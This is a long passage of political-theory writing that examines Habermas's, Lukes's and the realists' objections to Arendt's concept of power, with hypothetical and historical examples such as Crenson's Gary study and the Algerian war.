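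## Habermas's second objection: Arendt cannot see structural violence

Near the end of his 1976 essay, Habermas argued that Arendt's theory cannot account for structural violence. His first objection concerned politicians who compete for power that citizens have created, whereas this one concerns the citizens themselves. They may sincerely agree on something that harms them because they have never been able to discuss it properly. Arendt's definition counts whatever they then do together as power, and Habermas thought her theory left a critic with no grounds for objecting to it.

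### How people can create power that works against them

In Kenney's reconstruction, Habermas agrees with Arendt that no government can dominate people for long unless they recognise it as legitimate. But he doubts that lasting regimes have generally gained this recognition through opinions people formed by talking freely with one another. People can also recognise a regime because of illusions, which can last if something keeps people from examining them.

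In a hypothetical farming district, most people rent their land from a few families. Both the tenants and the families believe that anyone who has a bad harvest gets a rent reduction. But the families leave these reductions to their agents, who grant them only occasionally, to tenants they like. Tenants settle their rents privately and consider it rude to mention the figures, so nobody finds out. The tenants elect the landowning families to the district council because they think them fair. The council appoints constables, whom the tenants readily support, and the constables evict tenants who fall behind on rent.

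These tenants have power in Arendt's sense, because they support the council and act with it, and not out of fear. They also belong to the group whose power forces some of them off the land. Arendt's slave-owners, by contrast, acted in concert against people outside their group.

Habermas would call this *structural violence*, by which he means the unnoticed blocking of the communication in which people form convictions about legitimacy. In the district, a convention about good manners blocks that communication, and nobody experiences this as violence. An ideology, for Habermas, is an illusion that has acquired the strength of a common conviction. People who share an ideology can generate power just as people with sound convictions can, and once that power has taken the form of institutions, officials can use it against the people who generated it.

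Habermas had already linked domination with ideology in his 1966 review of *On Revolution*. Jay (1978) quotes a passage in which Habermas refuses to separate political force from social power, because both repress people. Habermas wrote that under conditions of social dependency, even the best right to political freedom "remains ideology". For example, a tenant may have the vote and the right to speak, but he will probably say nothing about rents at a public meeting if he needs his lease renewed. This tenant knows why he is silent, but the 1976 essay deals with a harder case, in which someone in his position doesn't realize there is anything to say.

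### Galtung's wider concept

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung had introduced the term "structural violence" in 1969 for something much broader. *Strukturelle Gewalt* (Braun 2021) explains that Galtung saw violence wherever people's condition is avoidably worse than it could be, even without a visible perpetrator. If children in a remote province die of a disease that a cheap vaccine prevents, because the health ministry has always spent its budget in the capital, their deaths count as structural violence even if every official followed the rules. Galtung wanted "peace" to mean more than the absence of fighting, so he counted avoidable injustice as violence.

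Blocked communication plays no part in that definition. The children's parents may know exactly why there is no vaccine and complain about it every day. In Habermas's sense, there is structural violence in the province only if something keeps the parents from working out whether the ministry deserves their support. Habermas's concept is closer to what Galtung later called *cultural violence*, the aspects of a culture, such as religion, ideology, art or science, that people can use to justify direct or structural violence. But Galtung was interested in the content of the justification, whereas Habermas asked whether people had a chance to question it.

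Many sociologists of violence reject Galtung's concept because it is so broad. Braun, who argues against a recent attempt to revive it, thinks the concept describes power rather than violence. This sense of power is much closer to "power over" than to Arendt's. If an unequal social structure already counts as violence, a researcher who explains riots by that structure is explaining violence by violence. Braun also asks who is supposed to observe the gap between people's actual and potential condition.

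Critics have also used the wider sense against Arendt. In *Recognizing Rage and Legitimate Acts of Violence*, Naranch (2015) argues that Arendt condemned racism as an ideology but could not see it as an advantage for white people that had built up over time in schools and other institutions. Naranch argues that this is why Arendt regarded the black student protests of the 1960s as little more than a rejection of politics.

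Naranch also recalls Arendt's argument that people feel rage when they think that conditions might change and their sense of justice is offended. They do not feel it at an incurable disease, an earthquake, or social conditions that seem unchangeable. The conditions that provoke rage are thus close to Galtung's avoidable shortfall, as seen by the people who suffer from it. But Arendt did not ask why people sometimes see conditions they could change as unchangeable. Habermas's concept is meant to help answer that question.

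### The demand for a standard

If people can sincerely agree because of an illusion, anyone who wants to criticise the council in the farming district needs a way to tell illusory convictions from sound ones. Neither the tenants' sincerity nor the size of their majority shows that their convictions are sound. Habermas looked instead at how people arrive at their convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his ideal as inclusive critical discussion, free of social and economic pressures, in which people treat one another as equals. Roughly, a conviction is sound if it would survive such a discussion. The tenants would probably give up their belief about their landlords once they compared rents.

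Habermas thought that Arendt could not adopt any standard of this kind because she separated truth from opinion. In her view, a statement that someone has recognised as true compels them and is beyond debate and consent, so a person who brings truth into politics wants to end the discussion. Verovsek quotes her warning against "tyrannies of 'truth'", which she considered politically as tyrannical as other forms of despotism. She held that citizens exchange opinions, which cannot be true in the strict sense. Habermas attributed this division to a classical idea of knowledge, which counts only what is certain and so excludes the conclusions of an argument about rents, for example. He thought that people can give better or worse reasons for their practical convictions too, and that a critic can test those reasons.

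Kenney replies that a standard would not protect anyone from ideology, because somebody would have to make sure the standard was not itself ideological and then persuade everyone else to accept it. He suspects Habermas of giving in to what Arendt called the philosopher's temptation to impose his own truth on human affairs. He thinks people resist an ideology by forming different opinions in discussion with one another. Arendt did not regard opinions as arbitrary. In a passage from *On Revolution* that Verovsek quotes, she says that opinions form in open discussion and public debate, and that where people have no opportunity for this there may be moods but "no opinion".

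That remark gets Arendt further than Habermas allowed. If a government's power rests on opinion, and opinion requires public debate, then a population that has never debated its government has only moods about it, and the government has less power than its popularity suggests. We can apply this test by finding out whether people had a chance to debate, without knowing which of their convictions are true. But Arendt didn't say enough about what counts as a chance. The tenants could meet whenever they liked, and they may have disagreed vigorously about roads and schools. This didn't help them, because they never discussed the belief that kept the landowners in office.

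Kenney's worry about who will vouch for the standard applies better to a list of correct convictions than to a procedure. Habermas does not claim to know in advance what the tenants should think. He does need somebody to judge whether their discussion was free enough, though, and this person claims to understand their situation better than they do. (Lukes has the same difficulty when he appeals to people's real interests.)

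### Can anyone detect it, and is it violence?

Kenney asks how anybody could detect structural violence if it operates unnoticed. Habermas's only criterion is blocked communication, and Kenney wonders whether there is any unblocked communication to compare it with. He also asks whether Habermas means that every illusion comes from structural violence. That would be implausible, since people can misjudge a government just because the subject is difficult.

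The question about detection is easier to answer than Kenney suggests, because an outsider may notice what the tenants don't. An investigator could collect the rents, show the tenants the list and see whether they change their minds about the landowners. If they do, and only the habit of keeping rents private had kept them from making such a list, then the habit was protecting the belief. If they vote as before, it probably wasn't. The investigator is comparing more and less blocked communication, so doesn't need to find a perfectly free discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even the salons and discussion societies from which Habermas took his ideal probably never fully realised it.

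The method works less well for convictions that no list can refute. Suppose the tenants also believe that people without land should not govern. The investigator could test that belief only by arranging a long discussion among equals. If the tenants then changed their minds, he could not easily tell whether he had removed an obstacle or merely talked them into a new view.

Conviction is also hard to tell from silence. Kenney cites Eastern Europe around 1989, where governments that had restricted public life for decades could not withstand a widely shared refusal. This is good evidence for Arendt's view that a government's power depends on opinion, but weak evidence for structural violence in Habermas's sense, because many of the people who had complied probably knew what they thought of their governments and only lacked a way to act on it together. A few years earlier, however, an observer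 would have had trouble distinguishing them from people who were sincerely convinced.

Kenney also asks why anyone should call this violence, and there is no good answer. He points out that Habermas had to give up Arendt's definition, the use of implements to coerce, and redefine violence as the capacity to prevent other people from perceiving their interests. The new definition identifies violence by its effect and does not say what a violent act is, so a tactful lie might qualify. The German word *Gewalt* makes the usage a little less strange, since it can also mean force or the authority of the state. Still, the term blurs a difference that matters to Arendt, because people under violence comply out of fear, while the tenants would willingly defend their council. Habermas could have dropped the word without weakening his argument, which depends only on communication being blocked and on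 what people then do with their mistaken convictions.

### Ideology, lying and majorities in Arendt's work

Arendt wrote extensively about how people come to hold false beliefs. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, an ideology starts from a single opinion and claims to know the hidden laws of history. It attracts people because it explains everything and follows logically from its premise, so no experience can refute it. As Kenney summarises her account, a movement that wants to put an ideology into practice must first turn facts into matters of opinion, then establish one opinion as the absolute truth and treat all disagreement as error. The movement tries to get rid of both facts and the variety of people's opinions because they stand in its way.

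*The Hidden Violence of Totalitarianism* (2007) points to an unexpected remark in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), where Arendt says that the way a totalitarian movement organises its followers is a more frightening expression of its violence than the killing of its opponents. This use of "violence" is not far from Habermas's, but Arendt's later definition hardly allows it.

Arendt's account of ideology covers movements that have a doctrine and an organisation to spread it, and the tenants have neither. Their belief doesn't explain history, and a short conversation could refute it if anyone thought to question it. People can accept a government for many years because of ordinary assumptions like this, which her theory of ideology doesn't describe.

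She came closer in two essays on lying. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), she separated factual truth from the truths of philosophers. Facts are fragile because they might have been otherwise and people know them only through witnesses and records. A government can try to remove them, as the Soviet authorities did when they left Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution out of their histories. Arendt held that widely differing opinions are legitimate as long as they respect the facts, and that freedom of opinion is a farce when people cannot get factual information. *Lying in Politics* (1971) deals with the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of Vietnam War decisions that had leaked to the press. Arendt found that officials had become so concerned with the image of American power that they deceived themselves, even though newspapers had already reported much of the study's contents.

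These essays weaken Habermas's claim that Arendt had no standard for criticising convictions. She objected to philosophers who wanted to replace opinion with truth, but she made access to facts a condition of forming opinions at all. By that standard, the tenants' support for the council is flawed because they never had the figures. Her account of self-deceived officials also shows that an illusion can persist after anyone has stopped knowingly lying. But the standard covers only facts, and the belief that people without land should not govern doesn't misstate any. Beliefs like that probably do more than mistakes about rents to make a government look legitimate.

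Kohn (2009), in *La dicotomía violencia-poder*, defends Arendt with a passage from *The Human Condition*, which says power is real only when people use words to disclose realities and not to veil their intentions. This test would rule out a council whose members won support by deceit, but not the district's council, because the landowners and tenants all believe what they say.

Arendt knew that people can silence others without using the implements of violence, since she remarked that a majority without a constitution can stifle dissent this way. But those dissenters know what they think and can usually see who prevents them from saying it, whereas the farming district has no dissenters to silence.

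Habermas later acknowledged limits on what rulers can do with other people's convictions. Kohn cites a passage in *Between Facts and Norms* where Habermas agrees with Arendt that no regime can enlarge the sources of its power at will. So a regime that benefits from an illusion may be able to protect it, but it cannot produce new convictions on demand. Experiments on AI persuasion bear on how far this still holds.

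### Promise and contract

Habermas's objection ends with a claim about what keeps people together after they have agreed. In his own theory, it is largely the reasons for their agreement. He thought Arendt had ruled out this answer when she denied that opinions could be true. She relied instead on people's capacity to make and keep promises. Habermas thought she had retreated to the contract theory of natural law, in which individuals found a state by agreeing to it, and had given up her own concept of action. The Hannah Arendt Center paraphrases the charge as "sleight of hand" and replies that he overlooked the difference between a promise and a contract.

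Kenney finds that difference in *On Revolution*, where Arendt separates two agreements that political theorists had combined under the name "social contract". In a mutual contract, people form a community by exchanging promises as equals. The result is an alliance, which the Romans called a *societas*. Arendt thought that settlers in North America had really made such contracts. In a contract with a ruler, each person separately gives up his strength and power to a government, supposedly for everyone's benefit, and merely consents to its rule. This second contract is a fiction about the origin of the state. Arendt's concept of power relies only on the mutual contract, in which people keep their power. Kenney adds that Habermas's discussion of natural law in *Theory and Practice* took its examples from Hobbes, Locke, Paine and Rousseau, whose ideas of contract Arendt had criticised.

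Kenney is right that Habermas put Arendt in the wrong tradition. Kohn's more ambitious defence is less convincing. On Kohn's reading, people who make promises in Arendt's sense accept a rule because each is fully convinced, by reasons, that it serves interests everyone could share, and they can do this only in public spaces free of distorted communication. That would give Arendt everything Habermas found missing, but only by attributing his theory to her. It also conflicts with Kenney's reading, in which people who exchange promises keep their different opinions and need not form a common will.

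Neither defence fully answers the objection. If Kohn is right, Arendt must be able to recognise distorted communication, which requires the kind of standard Habermas asked for. If Kenney is right, Arendt can explain how people who disagree stay together, but people can keep a promise for years without discovering that they made it under an illusion.

Arendt could reply that a mutual promise presupposes equality, so the tenants never made one with the families who can evict them. That reply would require a standard for how equal people must be before their promises count. Arendt usually thought of equality as something citizens grant one another in public life, whatever their differences in private. In that sense, the tenants may be the landowners' equals whenever the district assembles, even if they don't know what their neighbours pay in rent.

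## Lukes's objection: power defined as consent hides power over people

Habermas accepted Arendt's view that people create power by agreeing, and asked how to tell a sound agreement from an illusory one. Steven Lukes rejected the definition itself. He would say that the landowners in the farming district have power over their tenants, and that this power is so effective because the tenants have no complaint. Arendt's concept counts the tenants' willing support for the council as power, but not the landowners' hold on them.

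Lukes made his case in 1974 in a very short book, *Power: A Radical View*. The second edition (Lukes 2005) reprints the text almost unchanged and adds two chapters that correct it in places.

### Parsons, Arendt and the word "power"

Lukes thought that whenever people talk about power, they mean one party affecting another in some way that matters, but that they disagree about which ways matter. In 1974 he answered that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He thought Parsons and Arendt had chosen other criteria because these supported theories they already held.

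Parsons defined power by collective goals and refused to count threats without legitimation as power. By his definition, a tax office has power, but a gang that collects protection money does not. This suits his theory that shared values hold societies together. Lukes quotes the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's objection that authoritative decisions very often serve particular groups. Parsons takes a society's "collective goals" as given, though they may result from a struggle between unequal parties.

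Lukes believed that Arendt had done something similar. By tying power to consent and separating it from command, she defended her picture of a republic in which citizens argue and act without violence. He considered both definitions rationally defensible but preferred his own for two reasons. First, he thought Parsons and Arendt had offered "revisionary persuasive redefinitions", which keep a word with strong associations but change its meaning to favour the author's theory. In his view, both wrote about *power to* and ignored *power over*, so they lost sight of how some people get others to comply by overcoming or preventing opposition, which is what most students of power wanted to understand. Second, he thought his own terms could express everything Parsons and Arendt had to say, and more clearly.

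Arendt's use of the word "power" is closer to ordinary usage than Lukes's complaint suggests. Read (2011) points out in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* that the most general meaning of "power" in the Oxford English Dictionary is an ability to do something or to act upon a person or thing. Even Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good, and doesn't mention other people. Lukes later quoted Edmund Burke's remark that liberty, "when men act in bodies, is power", which is close to Arendt's concept. She departs from ordinary usage mainly in denying that one person can have power.

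Lukes also revised ordinary usage. He acknowledged that "exercising power" usually suggests that the exerciser is an individual and acts knowingly, and he proposed to drop both suggestions. In 2005 he conceded that it was an exaggeration to say that the central traditional meaning of "power" was securing compliance to domination.

Arendt did discuss domination. In her example of the slave-owners, which Lukes quotes, the masters have power over the slaves because they can act together. But this explains only the masters' side of the relationship. Slaves might comply because they are afraid, because they see no way out, or because they have come to believe what their masters tell them. Arendt's concept does little to distinguish these cases, whereas Lukes's does much more.

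### Three dimensions of power

Lukes developed his account during a long argument among political scientists about who ran American cities. Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven in the 1950s on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed others' proposals and whose proposals had failed. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes called this a one-dimensional view because Dahl looked for power only where people openly disagreed about a decision and one side got its way.

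Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming to a decision. They described how the mayor and business leaders of Baltimore made appointments and set up task forces to stop black residents' demands from becoming threatening political issues. This control of the agenda is the second dimension of power. But Bachrach and Baratz still looked for grievances, and if they found none, they presumed that people agreed with the existing arrangements.

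Lukes thought this presumption ruled out the most effective use of power, which is to keep people from having grievances at all. They may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, or because they believe God has ordained it. This is his third dimension of power, in which people secure compliance by shaping what others believe and want. They can do this through ordinary means such as schools, upbringing and control of information. The conflict is then latent, meaning that the interests of those who exercise power clash with real interests that the others may not know they have.

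All three dimensions of power could occur in the farming district. If some tenants propose a limit on rents and the landowning councillors vote it down, Dahl's method would detect the landowners' power. If the chairman keeps the proposal off the agenda, or the tenants never submit it because they expect him to block it, detecting that power requires Bachrach and Baratz's approach. And if no tenant has ever thought of limiting rents, because everyone believes that the families treat people fairly, only Lukes would look for power.

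However, Lukes cannot just point to the tenants' silence. He accepts that a researcher who claims to have found this kind of power must give reasons to think people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify how someone prevented it. People in an open conflict say what they would rather do, but when nobody objects, the researcher has to find this out in some other way.

### Gary and East Chicago

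Lukes's main example of how to do this is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that differences in pollution levels and in the cities' populations could not fully explain it. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. When East Chicago passed its law, it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the town.

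According to Crenson, US Steel kept the issue of air pollution from coming up for years without doing anything. People anticipated how the company would react, and its reputation for power was enough to deter them. When campaigners did raise the issue, executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but would not take a clear stand. One campaigner later said that something might have been accomplished if only there had been a fight. The company even influenced the content of the law that Gary finally passed, again without acting.

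Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test whether the pattern was general. Air pollution tended to get less attention as an issue where industry had a reputation for power or where people were concerned about attracting business. Part of his explanation was that the costs of pollution control fall on a few firms, which resist strongly, while the benefits are spread so widely that few people fight for them. Lukes admits in a note, however, that the correlations support Crenson's hypotheses only weakly, with most between 0.20 and 0.40 and a maximum of 0.61.

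The two-city comparison is good evidence that a company can get its way without open conflict, and even without acting. Someone who counted votes and vetoes in Gary would have missed this. The comparison is much weaker evidence that US Steel shaped what people wanted. The campaigners plainly had a grievance, and Lukes puts the study on the borderline between the second dimension and the third. Other residents may have hated the smoke but feared for their jobs. Lukes finds it more than plausible that they would have preferred not to be poisoned, but he assumes that cleaner air would not have increased unemployment. He also mentions the criticism that certain forms of American city government were poorly adapted to dealing with air pollution, which would explain some cities' inaction without reference to anyone's power.

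Arendt's concept describes part of what happened in Gary. As long as the residents did not act together against the smoke, they had no power in her sense to stop it. But her concept doesn't explain why they failed to act together, and it doesn't draw attention to how US Steel benefited from their inaction.

### Silence as evidence

Lukes also recommends John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), on quiescence and rebellion among miners in an Appalachian valley, as an example of the analysis he wants. The American political scientist James Scott, who doubted that the third dimension was common, conceded that Gaventa's book supports both a strong and a weak version of it. In the strong version, subordinate people come to believe in the values that justify their position, while in the weak one they only come to see it as natural and inevitable.

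In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott drew mainly on slavery, serfdom, untouchability and colonial rule, where people deferred to their superiors in public and criticised them in private. Slaves could speak in their own quarters and in secluded places of worship, and they passed on disguised criticism in songs, jokes and folktales. Scott concluded that what looks like consent is usually prudence. If he is right, a researcher who finds no grievance may have heard only what people say in front of the powerful. Lukes answered that Scott had chosen systems of open coercion, where one would least expect willing compliance. He added that a person can consent to being ruled and still resent how the rulers behave.

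A survey discussed by the economist Amartya Sen shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. Sen took this as a case of people quietly accepting deprivation. Lukes agrees, but notes that the widows may have adapted only their behaviour to a social norm, not their preferences.

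Even if the widows had come to expect little for themselves, it wouldn't follow that anyone's power was responsible. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster compares such cases to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and persuades himself that they are sour. Elster also thought it implausible that rulers could deliberately make people resigned, because he believed nobody can produce resignation by trying to. Lukes saw no reason to believe that, and he didn't think power had to be deliberate anyway. He cites John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869), in which men want "not a forced slave but a willing one" and use the whole of women's education to that end. Mill identifies a means and the people who benefit from it. The survey identifies neither, so it shows at most that the widows expected little, not that somebody had taught them to.

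### Does "influence" cover what Arendt meant?

Lukes's claim that his own terms can say everything Arendt says depends on a map he drew of the ways in which one party can significantly affect another. He based it on definitions by Bachrach and Baratz:

- Coercion: A gets B to comply by threatening to deprive B of something.
- Influence: A gets B to change course without making any such threat.
- Authority: B complies because A's command, or the procedure behind it, seems reasonable by B's own values.
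- Force: A achieves the aim by taking away B's choice.
- Manipulation: B complies without recognising the source or the exact nature of the demand.

Lukes always counts coercion, force and manipulation as power, because they involve a conflict of interests. He counts influence and authority as power only when there is such a conflict. He would therefore say that Arendt's citizens, who talk a matter over and then act together without a conflict of interests, influence one another but do not exercise power.

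Lukes was unsure whether rational persuasion is a form of power and influence. If A gives B a good reason, A has caused B to think differently, but B has accepted the reason freely, so Lukes was inclined to answer both yes and no. This is a problem for a classification meant to replace Arendt's vocabulary, because persuasion is central to her idea of politics.

A harder test is whether "influence" describes what a group loses when it can no longer act together. In a hypothetical coastal village, forty households meet every spring to repair the sea wall. Their interests don't conflict, because all their houses would flood without it. Then a rumour spreads that somebody has stolen from the repair fund. The households stop trusting one another, and next spring nobody turns up. They still influence one another. One family persuades another to move inland, and several copy a neighbour who has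 raised his doorstep. The villagers may influence one another as much as before, but they can no longer repair the wall together.

The villagers have lost an ability they had only as a group. Influence is one party's effect on another, and no amount of it adds up to that ability. Lukes could call the villagers' ability a capacity, and he noticed that Parsons and Arendt were writing about capacities. But his 1974 map includes only ways for A to affect B, so it leaves out what the villagers can do together, and he was wrong to claim that he had covered everything Arendt wanted to say.

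Lukes's terms are better at describing leverage. Suppose that dockers can close a port by striking, and the owner then installs machines that do their work. The dockers keep their power in Arendt's sense as long as they act together, but they have lost power over the owner. They used to be able to threaten him with deprivation, which Lukes would classify as coercion, but a strike would no longer deprive him of anything. Both concepts are needed to distinguish this case from that of the villagers, who lost the ability to act together without losing leverage over anybody.

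### Who decides what people's real interests are?

Lukes's 1974 definition works only if one can say what people's interests are. Dahl's followers had equated people's interests with the policies those people openly preferred. Lukes objected that people's wants may come from a system that works against their interests. In such cases, he said, their interests are what they would want if they were able to choose.

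The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already objected to this kind of argument. If analysts may assign "real" interests to a class, he wrote, they can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever those members disagree with them. Lukes tried to avoid this by leaving it to B to identify B's real interests, "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy" and, in particular, independently of A's power. He gave democratic participation as an example of such conditions.

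An observer can therefore look at what people do when the power over them weakens or when they see a way out. Lukes's most detailed example is the Indian caste system, which many people have described as an order that its lower members accept. Yet low castes often tried to rise by adopting Brahmin customs and rites, although this was forbidden in theory. Trying to rise within the hierarchy could still be a way of accepting it. Lukes found it more telling that many Untouchables had converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered an escape from discrimination. He conceded that such evidence would never be conclusive.

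Ted Benton, an early critic, replied that the observer still decides, because the observer chooses which imaginary conditions count as autonomous. It is unclear how much of A's power has to disappear before B's preferences are B's own, or how anyone could know that a third party hasn't taken A's place. And if the experiment requires a completely different upbringing, the resulting person may no longer be B in any useful sense.

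In 2005 Lukes gave up the idea that there is one correct set of real interests. He now said that what counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher wants to explain and with what methods, and that the researcher has to justify both. People also have several interests that can conflict. A believer who refuses life-saving treatment has an interest in her health and another in living by her faith, and no general rule determines which is the real one. This answers Benton, but it means that two researchers with different purposes could study the same obedient wife, and one could find domination where the other finds none. Lukes accepts this. He had always held that power is an "essentially contested" concept, whose proper use people will go on disputing because they disagree about morals and politics.

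Habermas's standard avoids part of this difficulty because he asked whether people had been able to examine their convictions together, so he didn't have to say what was good for them. Lukes asked whether someone's power had worked against people's interests. In the farming district, both questions lead to the same experiment with the list of rents. Lukes's reference to democratic participation brings him even closer to Habermas, because people who take part in politics on equal terms would presumably compare rents eventually.

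But the two standards can give different results. If a ministry suppressed all debate about a vaccination programme that people would have chosen anyway, Habermas would object to how they came to support it. On Lukes's 1974 definition, the ministry would have exercised power over them only if they had a real interest in deciding for themselves. Lukes was attracted to the view that people have such an interest but inclined against it, because it would make most influence count as power. If a congregation discussed its beliefs freely for years and still refused medicine, Habermas would have no grounds to object. An observer who counts health as an interest whatever people prefer, one of the options Lukes described in 2005, might still conclude that the preachers' power harms its members.

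Lukes also requires that someone be responsible. In his view, people exercise power only if they could have acted differently and could have found out what effects they were having. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if it never tested the medicine, because it could have done so. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. In the farming district, Habermas can call the result structural violence even if nobody invented the custom of keeping rents private. To call it power, Lukes would have to show that the landowners could have known how their agents treated the tenants. He could probably show this, since the landowners could have asked.

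Habermas's test is easier to defend, since applying it requires fewer opinions about how other people should live. Its weakness is that it treats blocked communication as the whole problem. The tenants who lost their farms would probably care more about the excessive rent they had been paying and who they had been paying it to.

### Domination as one kind of power

In 2005 Lukes also withdrew the definition on which he had based his objection to Arendt. He called it a mistake, because power is a capacity that people may never use, and because the powerful can advance other people's interests as well as harm them. His 1974 definition described domination, which is only one kind of power. He preferred to define power in social life as agents' ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse.

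Lukes borrowed two Latin words from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza to distinguish two senses of power. *Potentia* is the power of things and persons to exist and act, and *potestas* is the power of having someone else under one's control. He treats the second as a special case of the first. Groups can also have power, as long as their members manage to coordinate. His account therefore now covers the villagers and their sea wall, although he did not revise his earlier passage on Arendt.

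Lukes and Arendt would still disagree about whether a group can have power without using it. Lukes thought it could, whereas Arendt held that power exists only while people actualise it. Her example of the disrupted lecture fits his view better, since the majority there had power that it declined to use.

Lukes also stopped equating all power over people with domination. The American philosopher Thomas Wartenberg had pointed to parents, teachers and therapists, who may use their power over someone to increase that person's abilities. Amy Allen likewise argued that power to constrain others is a broader concept than domination. Allen and some other theorists call people's ability to act together *power with*. This keeps Arendt's insight while allowing both her concept and power over to count as forms of power.

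Read gives a different reason for keeping conflict out of the definition. He argues that nearly everyone in the debate about the dimensions of power, from Dahl onwards, associated power exclusively with conflict and so treated it as zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's equal loss. He thinks this view cannot explain relationships that mix conflict with cooperation, such as democratic competition under rules. Only one of two competing parties can win a seat, but if both respect the result, the winner can govern and the loser can try again. If the rules collapse, both may end up with less power than before. Read regards the theories of Parsons and Arendt as the most elaborate accounts of power that can grow or shrink overall, though he finds them "insightful but flawed".

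Read is right about elections but infers too quickly that conflict is zero-sum. A landlord who ruins his tenants out of spite acts against their interests without gaining anything comparable. Lukes's 1974 definition covers this case and does not require gains and losses to be equal.

Separating power over from power with lets us ask how far the first depends on the second. The slave-owners needed each other, and the landowners need the tenants who vote for them and support the constables. But Lukes never claimed that power over people always requires cooperation. He quotes Spinoza's list of ways one man can have another in his power, which include tying him up, disarming him, frightening him and binding him with favours. One person can do any of these to another without help. Whether a ruler could do them to millions of people without many helpers is a question of fact that neither Lukes's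 definition nor Arendt's can settle.

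## Realist objections: coercion, organisation and material means

Realists prefer to start from questions of fact, such as how a few people have managed to disarm and frighten millions. They doubt that Arendt's concept of power helps to answer such questions. In their view, the concept describes citizens who agree to act together and neglects the weapons, organisations and buildings that keep most governments going.

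### Who the realists are

"Realist" is a loose label for sociologists of domination, political theorists who start from conflict, and scholars of international politics. Many of them were not responding to Arendt.

The sociologists take their question from Weber, who asked how rulers get people to obey. Heinrich Popitz (1925–2002), a German sociologist, looked for answers in small groups, where one can watch inequality begin. Michael Mann, a British-born sociologist, wrote a four-volume history of power from prehistory onwards. He treats military power as a source of power separate from ideological, economic and political power. Mann (1984) also complained that the leading theories of the state, despite their disagreements, all denied it any significant power of its own.

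*Rethinking the Classical Legacy* (Arndt, 2019) lists Mills and the German jurist Carl Schmitt among the theorists of conflict. Mills called all politics a struggle for power, and Schmitt reduced politics to the distinction between friend and enemy. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe likewise calls politics "a contest for power" and not an exchange of opinions. In *Violence and Power* (2007), Keith Breen criticises Arendt without simply siding with the realists. He takes Weber as his example of a realist and thinks Arendt answered Weber's one-sided picture of politics with an equally one-sided one.

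Realists in international relations start from the fact that states have no government above them and must look after their own security. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz measured a state's power by its capabilities, such as population, resources and military strength. *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons* draws on Arendt to argue that Waltz's assumptions about power let him present nuclear weapons as a source of security although they threaten humanity. Hans Morgenthau, an older realist and a friend of Arendt's, was closer to her view. He defined political power as control over other people's minds and actions, and thought that a state that actually uses violence has exchanged political power for military power.

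Realists can object to Arendt without equating power with violence. Their more serious objection is that no one can explain how power arises, or why it lasts, without referring to coercion, organisation and material means.

### Violence that helps to create power

Arendt wrote that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it". Jo (2021), in *Violence as an Expression of Power*, objects that she ignored cases in which violence expresses power, such as the Algerian Revolution and a government's use of violence against criminals. On Jo's account, a decision to use violence arises from power that someone already has. Officials can reach that decision through exchanges within a bureaucracy, and an anti-colonial group can do so through exchanges with its supporters, but there is no such exchange between colonial rulers and the people they oppress. Jo therefore thinks it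 unrealistic to expect violence to disappear where power is complete.

Much of this is compatible with Arendt's view, since she also thought that people need power before they can use violence on any scale. Violence that expresses a movement's existing power did not create that power. Only a case where violence came first would contradict her, and the early part of the Algerian war is a better example than Jo's argument about decisions.

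In November 1954 the National Liberation Front (FLN), then a small organisation that few Algerians knew, began attacking French targets. In August 1955 its fighters and villagers they had mobilised killed more than a hundred people around the port of Philippeville, many of them European settlers. Soldiers and settlers retaliated by killing Algerians who had taken no part, over a thousand by the French count and many thousands by the FLN's. Moderates who had hoped to negotiate with France now had little to offer, and Ferhat Abbas, the best known of them, joined the FLN the following year. The FLN also killed Algerians who worked for the French or supported a rival nationalist movement.

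This violence changed what other people were likely to do. The attacks proved that the organisation existed, the reprisals made it dangerous to stay neutral, and killing rivals left people with no other organisation to join. By 1957 far more Algerians were acting together behind the FLN than in 1954.

Arendt could reply that the FLN gained no further power until Algerians acted together. The reprisals gave them a reason to join, but they still had to hide fighters, pay the FLN's levies and keep its secrets. If they had fled or informed on one another, the same massacre would have left the FLN weaker. Menge (2019), in *Violence and the materiality of power*, agrees that violence alone never generates power and claims only that it can contribute, which seems right about Algeria. Arendt's claim that violence is "utterly incapable" of creating power is defensible if it means creating power unaided,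 but few of her critics believe that violence can do that.

Arendt knew the argument for violence that Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who worked for the FLN, had drawn from this war. In *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), he described how fighting binds people together. Arendt agreed, but she thought the bond short-lived and knew of no political body founded on it. Bernstein (2011) notes in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* that she found Fanon more doubtful about violence than his admirers were, because he warned that total brutality soon defeats a movement unless somebody combats it.

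Events at independence in 1962 partly support her. The FLN's leaders immediately fought one another for control of the new state. The winners had the backing of the army stationed in Tunisia and Morocco, which was intact and well organised, while the fighters inside Algeria were exhausted. Shared danger had not held the movement together. But the war had built an organisation that could govern, and the FLN remained the only legal party until 1989.

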